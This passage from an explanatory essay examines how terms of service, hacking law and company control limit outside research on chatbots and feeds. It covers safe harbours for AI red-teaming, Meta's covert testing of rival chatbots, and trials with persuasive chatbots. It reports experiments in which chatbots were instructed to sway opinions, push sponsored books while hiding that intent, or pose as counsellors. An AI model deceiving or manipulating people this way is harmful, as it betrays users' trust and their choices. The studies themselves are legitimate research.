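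The AI companies also restrict safety testing. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards, but the same policy allows "model evaluation and benchmarking". The policy defines neither term, so a researcher who measures how often ChatGPT flatters people can't be sure which she is doing. Anthropic requires prior authorisation for jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into producing something it should refuse. It also forbids customers to use Claude to get around other platforms' terms, so a researcher who used Claude to scrape Facebook could break both Facebook's terms and Anthropic's.

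### Approval from an ethics board doesn't help

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. An ethics board may let psychologists deceive participants, but it can't exempt them from their contract with an AI company. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek all had rules against impersonating humans, which could stop a psychologist from testing whether people respond differently to a chatbot they believe is a person. Anthropic's ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques could also affect studies of persuasion.

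OpenAI forbids using its models to infer sensitive attributes of individuals, and Anthropic forbids using its own in systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. These rules could hinder researchers who want to use software to detect loneliness in thousands of conversations, as OpenAI's own researchers did. The problem may be smaller than Davidson and colleagues feared, because Anthropic's current policy exempts some analysis from this part of its rules. The analysis must be either consented to or aggregated and anonymised, and nobody may use it for the surveillance that the rules are meant to prevent. On that reading, most studies with consenting participants should be allowed, though a university's lawyers might want written confirmation.

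The terms can also change during a three-year project. OpenAI promises individual users 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm them. Davidson and colleagues point out that universities and funders would have to keep checking the rules of every model their projects use, and consider this unsustainable.

### What a company can do in court

Terms of service are a contract, so a company can sue for the losses that a breach causes, though most research causes few. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the dispute was over a data firm's scraping of LinkedIn profiles. A federal appeals court found in April 2022 that scraping public pages probably wasn't hacking. But later that year the trial court ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, and the firm accepted a judgment of $500,000.

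The bigger worry used to be the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking. It criminalises accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access, and it allows private lawsuits. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorised access, a researcher who broke them by using a made-up profile would be committing a federal crime.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers who planned to test job sites for discrimination, using fictitious job seekers and employers, asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., whether breaking the sites' terms would be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The judge held that breaking a site's terms is not by itself a crime under the Act. He then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution. Other courts don't have to follow his ruling.

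The Supreme Court adopted a similarly narrow reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The court held that he hadn't broken the Act, because a person exceeds authorised access only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to him, and his motive doesn't matter. In a footnote, it declined to say whether a contract can put something off limits or only a technical barrier can.

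The researcher's risk is therefore low when she reads public pages, higher when she collects data behind a login, and highest when she continues after the company has blocked her and told her in writing to stop. The same appeals court held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a company had broken the Act by continuing after such a block and warning, and *Van Buren* didn't clearly overrule that.

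Copyright law is another concern because it bans breaking the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and in 2024 it refused one for research on bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Office accepted that the research was important, but found that researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' terms and account bans rather than the law on digital locks. An exemption wouldn't have stopped companies from closing accounts, but the refusal left researchers without a clear statement that their methods are legal.

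### Two browser extensions that Facebook opposed

Two research teams tried to avoid scraping Facebook directly by asking its users for help. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy ran the Ad Observatory at New York University (NYU). Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why it had targeted them with each ad. Facebook's own public archive of ads didn't include most of this targeting information.

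In October 2020 Facebook told the team to stop. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to CrowdTangle. The company said the extension collected information about people who hadn't installed it, and that an FTC privacy order required it to act. The researchers answered that those people were advertisers, whose names were already public. Within days an FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research.

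Facebook had some reason to be nervous, since the order followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal. But the NYU extension collected ads, and the people who installed it knew what it did. Facebook never took the team to court, and didn't need to, because it controlled the accounts.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, had about 1,500 volunteers install a browser extension that recorded what Instagram showed them. Its early results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing more skin. In May 2021 Facebook told the group that the project broke its terms and European privacy law, and according to AlgorithmWatch it threatened "more formal engagement" if the two sides couldn't resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch ended the project that July and deleted the data, because it couldn't afford to fight a company of that size. Facebook denied that it had threatened to sue. Even if that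 is true, a small organisation has to consider that such a phrase might mean a lawsuit.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research formed in 2022 in response to the NYU case and now has about 500 members in 47 countries, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

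X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech and falsehoods on the platform, using scraped posts for some of them. In July 2023 X accused it of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, as Kolodny recounts in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. X claimed that CCDH had violated X's terms and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and sought compensation for lost advertising.

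A federal judge in California dismissed X's case against CCDH on 25 March 2024 (Knight Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). He wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X was trying to use a contract about scraping to recover money it had lost because advertisers read CCDH's reports. It had not accused CCDH of defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. The hacking claim also failed, partly because X hadn't shown the kind of technical damage the Act covers.

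The ruling protects researchers from one way of calculating damages but doesn't give anyone a right to scrape, and X appealed against it. In November 2024 X added to its terms a fixed charge of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views or requests in a day in breach of the rules. If courts enforce that clause, X will no longer have to prove its losses from a breach. A university team studying a national election could easily collect several million posts.

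Winning in one court may not end the matter either. X has also sued Media Matters, another group that criticised it, in more than one country. Varona (2025) reports in *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* that an American appeals court lifted an order blocking the Irish case, which concerns an allegedly defamatory article.

### US visa bans

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a policy of refusing US visas to foreigners who "censor" Americans. On 19 December, two weeks after the EU fined X, he determined that CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, a British citizen and lawful permanent resident of the United States, could be deported. Four days later Rubio announced that he was barring Ahmed and four others from the country: Clare Melford, whose organisation rated news sites for disinformation; two leaders of a German charity for victims of online abuse;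 and Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. On 25 December Ahmed obtained a temporary court order against his detention.

In a cable that month, the State Department extended the policy to ordinary workers. It told consular officers to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking, content moderation, "trust and safety" or combating misinformation, and to look for grounds to refuse those who had. The policy applies whether or not a person broke a platform's terms. A foreign academic who studies whether chatbots spread political falsehoods might reasonably wonder whether it covers her.

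The coalition sued in March 2026. It told the court that some foreign members had narrowed their research, stopped speaking in public or withdrawn from joint projects, and that it had suspended its in-person events in the United States. The government regards these people's work as censorship, and some of them did campaign for platforms to remove posts or for advertisers to leave. On 14 July, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy, finding that the coalition was likely to show that it violates the First Amendment by burdening speech based on viewpoint.

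That order is provisional. According to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the two sides were still arguing over a request to clarify what it covers. The institute helps represent the coalition.

### When Meta tested its rivals

Companies break each other's rules too. The Meta contractors who posed as teenagers worked on a project called Cannes, which was still active on 21 April 2026. Constantin reports that they opened dummy accounts for under-18s on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI without the three companies' knowledge, and that they sent more than 45,000 prompts in a single round that finished in August 2025. In one prompt, a contractor posed as a pregnant 13-year-old and asked where to buy pills.

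OpenAI's terms require accurate registration details, which rules out a false birth date. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) adds that OpenAI bars unsolicited safety testing, that Character.AI prohibits misrepresented personas and that Google restricts misleading activity. Character.AI said the project had violated its terms, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*. OpenAI said it was looking into the matter. Google hadn't approved the tests but said it couldn't tell from the information available whether they broke its rules.

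Meta called the work "a responsible, industry-standard practice" and denied training its own models on the answers. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, disputed that months of testing with fake children's accounts was standard. Some former contractors were uneasy about writing sexual prompts in a child's voice.

There is a good case for the tests themselves, since parents would like to know what a chatbot tells a pregnant 13-year-old, and a company that knows it is being tested can prepare. But Meta didn't publish what it found, and the same argument would justify a university doing the work and publishing it. A university would risk more, since it probably needs the accounts for other research and has less money for lawyers. Meta's objection to the NYU team is harder to take seriously now that its own contractors have secretly used fake accounts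 to collect rivals' data.

### Safe harbours for testing AI

A safe harbour is a promise, or a law, that protects researchers who follow certain rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to make two such promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its policy for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for this testing.

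Longpre and colleagues took their idea of good faith from a 2022 Justice Department policy, under which prosecutors should not charge security researchers who try to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to improve security. That policy concerns security flaws, but Longpre and colleagues wanted to cover any unwanted behaviour that a company's rules normally forbid people to elicit, such as bias or advice on self-harm.

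Their evidence that researchers need this came largely from informal discussions with each other and with colleagues. That is weak survey evidence, but the authors included many of the people who do this work. They described researchers who waited to see whether others got into trouble first, shared findings only with friends, or chose less sensitive subjects. One author, the film artist Reid Southen, had lost accounts with the image generator Midjourney while documenting how it reproduced scenes from films. Companies run access programmes for selected researchers, but the authors reported a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get in.

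One objection is that abusers would claim the same protection. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon and someone testing whether the chatbot gives them out may type the same words, and the company sees only those words. This matters little for the legal promise, because the company could still sue anyone who hadn't followed the reporting rules, and the promise wouldn't bind the police. The technical promise is riskier, because a company that must investigate before it suspends an account may leave a dangerous person with access in the meantime.

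Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted universities or nonprofits decide which accounts belong to genuine researchers, or giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. The first option addresses most of the objection but excludes people without an institution, like Southen, unless a nonprofit vouches for them. In a 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and another group of researchers also proposed standard forms for reporting flaws and a centre to pass reports between companies, since a trick that works on one model often works on others.

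Companies have adopted parts of this. Anthropic allows security testing within authorised bug bounty and disclosure programmes, and lets people in some fields, including cybersecurity and the life sciences, apply for looser safeguards. OpenAI lets users appeal against suspensions and may grant exceptions to chosen partners. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for many companies, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research that its clients can adopt. But neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage policy contains a general promise to leave good-faith researchers alone. Under both, the company still chooses whom to trust, which is the arrangement Longpre and colleagues had complained about.

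### Would a safe harbour cover experiments on users?

Longpre and colleagues' proposal protects only people who test a system. Under it, a team could ask a chatbot ten thousand times whether to quit a job in a rage, and publish how often it said yes. The proposal doesn't address giving a flattering chatbot to a thousand people to see how many quit.

Longpre and colleagues drew on earlier proposals for social media that would protect researchers and journalists who collect data from platforms. Those proposals cover observing users, and wouldn't let an outsider change what users see.

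Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to add a standard "Research Use" clause to their terms, permitting genuine research on sensitive topics if it has appropriate ethical oversight. They say an exception would help with creating fake personas for experiments, for example. Under such a clause, a psychologist with her ethics board's approval could build a deliberately manipulative chatbot on a commercial model and test it on people she had recruited, without worrying that the model's maker would cut off her access partway through the study.

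The clause would bind only the company that made the model. It wouldn't have protected the Zurich team from Reddit, which threatened legal action over what the team's bots did on its site. It also wouldn't let outside researchers randomise which version of ChatGPT OpenAI's customers receive, because that requires control of the service, and the clause covers only lawsuits and account bans.

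## How much can outside researchers learn by experiment without the company's help?

Outside researchers can't choose which version of ChatGPT or which feed a company's users get, but they can pay some of those users to make changes themselves. Volunteers have let researchers reorder their feeds, switched settings, given up AI for two weeks and talked to chatbots set up to manipulate them. These experiments have produced good evidence about how AI and algorithms influence people who agree to take part, but much less about everyone else or about the versions a company is currently testing.

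### Reordering the feed in the user's browser

X ranks posts on its own servers, but software installed in a user's browser can rearrange them when they arrive. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used such software to test whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party.

Participants installed a browser extension. Whenever they opened X's main feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server. A language model there scored each political post on eight signs of hostility towards opponents or democracy, such as support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. The extension then displayed the reordered feed, after a delay of about three seconds.

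The researchers left every participant's feed unchanged for three days and then ran two experiments for a week. In the first, they pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen half of the participants, who saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the second, they added about 11 hostile posts a day. They had to take these from other participants' feeds because they had no access to X's full stock of posts.

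The 1,256 people who finished rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but the survey after the experiment showed no lasting effect on their emotions.

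In *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, Becker (2025) called this some of the clearest causal evidence to date that social media algorithms shape polarisation. The design deserves the praise, but the estimates are imprecise. Judging by the width of the intervals, each experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 3 degrees or more, so the true effects may well be smaller than reported. But the two experiments moved people's feelings in opposite directions, as predicted, which would rarely happen by chance.

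A field experiment can still work when participants have consented to it. About 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, even though they had agreed to take part and knew they had installed it.

The extension didn't work in X's phone app, so participants had to use X on a computer. All of them were Democrats or Republicans who already saw a fair amount of politics, and the study took place during the 2024 election campaign. More basically, Piccardi and colleagues tested their own way of ordering posts, not X's. Researchers could presumably use an extension to rewrite a chatbot's replies too, but they would be measuring the effect of their own rewriting, not of the model the company wants to release.

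### Paying people to change a setting

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed that showed only posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Because X already offered this choice, the experiment could test its real algorithm without the company's involvement. The 4,965 Americans who finished the study used their own accounts.

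Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The experiment therefore switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others, and only switching it on changed their political views. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on a combined measure of views on policy and current events (p = 0.004). For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch significantly affected party loyalty or dislike of the other party.

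The researchers think the effect was one-sided because the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts and sees their posts.

That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that people who started with the algorithm differed from those who started without it. Random assignment makes the comparison fair within each group, but it doesn't make the two groups alike. Someone who had chosen a chronological feed might react more strongly to an algorithm than someone who had never touched the setting. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for differences in age, education and use of X, but they acknowledge that they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

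The researchers also describe the limits of working without X's help. They could check only some participants' settings directly, and about 89% of those people had kept the assigned feed. For the rest, they relied on what participants reported. Their sample was also smaller than X could have provided. The main result is based on about 1,200 people who began with the chronological feed, too few to establish which kinds of users the algorithm influenced most. X could also have changed the algorithm during the study without telling anyone.

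Researchers could use the same method on any setting that a chatbot offers, such as a choice of tone, but not on a version that the company gives only to its own test group.

### Paying people to give up AI

Zhao and colleagues studied what happens when ChatGPT users stop using AI. Their 625 participants gave up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked whether participants had sent messages from their ChatGPT accounts on any device.

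Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). Two weeks after the experiment, when people could use AI again, the gap was 0.16 (p = 0.016). The fourteen-day group also reported seeing people in person more often (p = 0.019) and having more social support (p = 0.015). The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state, general well-being or hours worked.

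Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, not for company. The proposed explanation is that people ask a chatbot for a recipe instead of asking their mother. Some participants described this, although only 7.7% of the fourteen-day group's written answers mentioned turning to people instead of AI for help or conversation.

Unlike OpenAI and MIT's trial, which gave everyone a chatbot, this study had a group that went without AI. But the evidence for an effect on loneliness isn't very strong. Zhao and colleagues had planned for an effect of 0.3 standard deviations and found one a third of that size. They had also planned to compare people's final answers with their first ones, but their main analysis included all the surveys in between. They report that analyzing the final answers alone gave effects of similar size and direction. People also know when they have given up AI,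 so those who went without it for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable and answered accordingly. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by asking the other group to abstain for a day, but giving up ChatGPT for a day is only a small sacrifice.

The one-day group had the easier task, but only 74.3% completed the final survey, compared with 85.9% of the fourteen-day group. The bonuses may explain this, because people earned $80 for abstaining for fourteen days and $5.71 for one.

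Unequal dropout can create an effect where none exists. Suppose the more sociable members of the one-day group dropped out. Those who remained would be lonelier on average, and fourteen days without AI would look more beneficial than it was. If the lonelier members dropped out instead, the study would understate the benefit. Zhao and colleagues gave more weight to participants who resembled the dropouts and got similar results. This standard remedy can only correct for characteristics that the researchers recorded.

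About 19% of the people in the fourteen-day group who finished had used AI when they weren't supposed to, which probably made the measured effect smaller. Even with perfect compliance, the experiment would only compare having AI with not having it. OpenAI couldn't learn from the result what to change to make ChatGPT less isolating.

### Giving people a chatbot that tries to persuade them

Researchers have much more control if they rent a model and recruit people to talk to it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the participants' answers with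 those of people who had no such conversation.

On average, the chatbots moved opinions by 9.4 points. The researchers had randomised many features of the chatbots, so they could also work out what made them persuasive:

| What the researchers compared | Difference in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| A newer GPT-4o (March 2025) against an older one (August 2024) | +3.5 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence against a plain instruction to persuade | +2.3 points |
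| A model trained with ten times more computing power | +1.6 points |
| Arguments tailored to the individual against untailored ones | +0.4 points |

The small effect of tailoring fits the Reddit experiment, in which profiling people made little difference. More surprisingly, the comparison of the two versions of GPT-4o shows that outsiders can sometimes test a company's update. The newer version was more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers could discover this only because they had access to both versions.

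Outsiders can also compare rival companies' products. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned people to models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI. No company could easily do that with its own users. Outside researchers can measure people's actions as well as their stated opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots urged people to sign real British petitions, while a control group chatted about neutral subjects such as recycling.

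One objection to such trials is that participants are paid to have a conversation they might never have chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how many people would willingly sit through a long, fact-heavy political argument with a chatbot. Their participants needed only two turns to be paid but continued for seven on average, so they probably didn't find the conversations too tedious. The trial measures how persuasive a chatbot is once somebody is talking to it about politics, but it doesn't measure how often people have such conversations.

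Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that most of these trials measure a change of attitude just after one conversation, and pay little attention to what people think the chatbot is or whose interests they think it serves. They read transcripts from an earlier trial in which a chatbot argued with believers in conspiracy theories. Some people dismissed it as naive, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." An average change in belief doesn't show such reactions, which is a good reason to publish and read transcripts. But a trial can still measure how much a chatbot persuades people without explaining why, and Wardle and colleagues regard randomised trials as essential, though not sufficient.

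Researchers can also survey participants again later. When Hackenburg and colleagues did so after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes a follow-up after a median of 4.5 to 10 months, depending on the study. Such surveys can show how long the effect of one conversation lasts, but many people talk to a chatbot every day, and the effect of doing that for ten months could be quite different.

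### Hiding adverts from people who have agreed to be deceived

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). That month, three Princeton researchers, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, started an experiment on how well a chatbot could push products without people noticing, which they reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five leading models.

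Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score below is the share of each person's guesses that were right, averaged across people, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
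| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot had instructions to sell. The labels barely helped, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could easily be chance. That should worry anyone who hopes to regulate chatbot adverts like search adverts. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an earlier and much smaller experiment, almost half the participants noticed no adverts even when the chatbot disclosed them.

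Salvi and colleagues hid the manipulation from participants, but recruited only people who had said in advance, on the recruitment site Prolific, that they would take part in studies involving deception. Princeton's ethics board approved the plan. At the end, the researchers explained what they had done, identified the sponsored books and let people reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar instead. In each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points. The Zurich team had argued that it needed unaware participants, and for some questions, people who have agreed in general to be deceived come fairly close to that.

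It is easy to talk someone into a free e-book, and Salvi and colleagues note that people might be more careful with an expensive purchase. They add that people might grow either more trusting or more suspicious after months of using the same assistant. The researchers also wrote the sales instructions themselves, so their experiment shows what a chatbot can do when told to sell, but only OpenAI can randomly vary the adverts in ChatGPT and see what its customers buy.

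### Asking users for their chat histories

ChatGPT users can download their conversations and give them to researchers. In Europe they have a legal right to a copy of their data, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) relied on that right to collect chat histories from volunteers.

The persuasion trial, the advertising experiment and the study of giving up AI all recruited people through Prolific. If those people let ChatGPT fill in their surveys, the researchers would partly be measuring ChatGPT's output instead of people's opinions. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used donated histories to examine how often this happens in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*.

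For an earlier study, 767 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated their chat histories. The team invited them to share their Prolific records too, and 408 provided usable records. It then looked for conversations during a Prolific study and used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had helped with the answers. Of 712,930 submissions over about three years, ChatGPT had helped with 7,100, or 1%. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of those. The researchers running the studies approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly banned AI.

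This is reassuring for the trials, though perhaps less than it seems, because about three-quarters of the donors also used other chatbots, whose records the team didn't have. The donors were also an unusual group, because they had to be willing to share their conversations in one study and their work records in another.

The records revealed AI use that a survey would have missed. When the team asked a separate sample of Prolific workers, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study, whereas the records showed that 68% of the donors had. The groups aren't strictly comparable, since all the donors were regular ChatGPT users, but so were 63% of people in a follow-up to the survey. Many respondents had probably forgotten using AI or preferred not to mention it.

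The consent process was somewhat incomplete. When the team asked previous donors for their Prolific records, it didn't tell them that it had picked them because of their earlier donations. The consent form said only that a coded identifier might connect their answers to "prior research records." A more specific form might have deterred people with something to hide, but those people might also reasonably have wanted to know why they were picked.

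Donated histories can cover long periods and places that experiments leave out. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. But like other logs, donated histories show what people ask ChatGPT, not how its answers affect them.

Researchers could get around this if they knew which version of an A/B test each donor had received. The files that *Bowling with ChatGPT* lists show which model produced each answer and which answers users rated, but not which test a user was in. Even with that information, researchers might have too few donors who received the new version. If a company tries it on 1% of its users, a thousand donors will include about ten who received it.

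### Working with Meta on the 2020 election

Researchers can instead ask the company for help. Meta and a group of academics worked together on a large scale for the 2020 US election, and published their first four papers in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In one experiment, they replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users. These users saw quite different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. In another experiment, they removed reshared posts from users' feeds, which reduced those users' knowledge of politics.

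Meta paid for the research, but the academics refused payment for their time. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout."

The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who watched more than 500 hours of meetings and described the arrangement as "independence by permission". In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he said the studies were rigorous, ethical and trustworthy, and that the academics could never have done them alone. The academics had the final say over research design and interpretation, but Wagner didn't think other researchers should copy the arrangement.

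Meta decided what the academics could ask for. It kept the raw data on its own systems and could block work that it thought endangered users' privacy or broke the law. It let them test only fairly simple changes, such as a chronological feed, and refused when some wanted to invent new kinds of feed that might reduce polarisation.

The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what was possible. One team asked for network data, showing who was connected to whom, and didn't get it. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

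Meta also influenced the order of the work. Its researchers expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing them first, so the first headlines were mostly about how little Facebook's algorithm seemed to matter. The recommendation may have been innocent, since experiments are quicker to analyse than the project's other studies, and the academics agreed to the plan. But Meta benefited, and its executive Nick Clegg presented the results as further evidence that its platforms weren't to blame for polarisation. Wagner thought Clegg claimed more than the papers did.

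A year later, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) criticized the feed experiment. Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the experiment's paper hadn't taken them into account. Bagchi and colleagues showed that these changes had systematically reduced misinformation in people's feeds.

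This doesn't undo the random assignment, because both groups were using Facebook during the same weeks. But it means that for part of the study, the researchers were comparing a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm, so readers could easily have concluded that Facebook's normal algorithm limited misinformation better than it really did. University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, noted that 12 of the paper's co-authors came from Meta. Working with the company evidently didn't guarantee that the paper would account for the company's changes to the feed.

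The independent experiment on X suggests another reason why the Meta project found so little. Meta and the academics turned the algorithm off for people who had been using it for years. If Gauthier and colleagues are right that an algorithm's harm or benefit occurs when people first start using it and then persists, turning it off would show no effect, however many people took part. This isn't certain, because X is a different platform with a different owner. Still, four academics working without X's cooperation studied a question that hadn't been addressed in the larger project.

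### Who and what these experiments miss

Money can make up for some of the difference in scale. By Lehr's rule, two equal groups drawn from the 77,000 people in the persuasion trial would be enough to detect an effect of about d = 0.02, as small as the ones Facebook reported in 2014. But that trial took each person only a few minutes. Longer studies cost much more, and studies of rare harms need many people. If a chatbot doubled the share of users who had a mental health crisis from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, detecting the increase reliably would take about 24,000 people in each group. Paying them what Zhao and colleagues paid for a two-week study would cost about $3 million, before other expenses. A platform with hundreds of millions of users could enrol that many people in an afternoon at almost no cost.

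Outside researchers also can't compare two versions of a model on its actual users. If the company sells access to both versions, they can compare them on recruits, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. But recruits are doing a task with an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas a ChatGPT user may have been confiding in the same assistant for a year. And outsiders may never get access to a version that the company tests and drops.

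These experiments were also short. The longest lasted seven weeks, but dependence on a chatbot may take many months to develop. Few volunteers will keep to an assigned version for that long, and the model would probably change several times over those months.

The last group that researchers miss is the people who don't volunteer. Each study lost most of its potential participants before it had a result:

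| What people had to do | Entered screening or were contacted | Counted in the final results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let researchers reorder their X feed | 5,626 | 1,256 | 22% |
| Keep an assigned X setting for seven weeks | 13,265 | 4,965 | 37% |
| Give up AI for one or fourteen days | 7,900 | 500 who completed the final survey | 6% |
| Donate ChatGPT histories and work records | 4,600 | 408 | 9% |

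Many of these people were ineligible, often because they used the wrong browser or rarely used the service. But some of the rules excluded the people a researcher might worry about. The study of giving up AI accepted only people willing to go without it for $40 a week. Someone who can't bear to be without ChatGPT would probably say no, so the study could easily miss the strongest effects. Teenagers are mostly missing too, since studies like these usually recruit adults.

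Despite these serious gaps, the research is still important. With people's consent and no help from the company, researchers have shown that X's algorithm can shift political opinions, that a model update can make a chatbot more persuasive and less accurate, and that a "Sponsored" label does little to protect shoppers from a chatbot that is trying to sell them something. Governments could reasonably act on findings like these now, because the effects appeared in thousands of volunteers and at least some people outside the samples are very likely susceptible too.

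Trials with volunteers are less useful for showing that a product is safe. If a trial of a few hundred adult volunteers finds no harm from a companion chatbot, the chatbot may still be harming people who would never volunteer, such as a fifteen-year-old who talks to it all night.

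## Should the rules be made more equal, and how?

Some critics want companies to ask permission for their experiments, as universities do. Others would rather give outside researchers more of the freedom companies have. Either change would make the rules more equal, but there are decent reasons for them to differ.

### Why companies might deserve looser rules

A company such as OpenAI will replace its current model whether or not anyone runs an experiment, so its users face the risk of a bad update either way. Testing the update on some users first exposes fewer people to that risk. A university team that tries a manipulative chatbot on people, however, creates a risk that wouldn't otherwise have existed.

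Users also chose the company's service. They expect it to change, they can leave, and the company loses money if they do. The members of r/changemyview chose to deal with Reddit and each other, but not with researchers whose bots posed as trauma counsellors.

Another argument is the time that ethics review would take. Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft were running 20,000 experiments a year, and a committee that spent half an hour on each would need 10,000 hours a year.

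### Why the tester matters less than the test

These arguments support looser rules for ordinary product tests, but companies also run other kinds of tests. OkCupid told bad matches they were good ones, which it didn't need to do to keep its site running, and Chai presumably never meant to release the slower chatbot it tested. Those tests added a risk for users, just as they would have if a university had run them.

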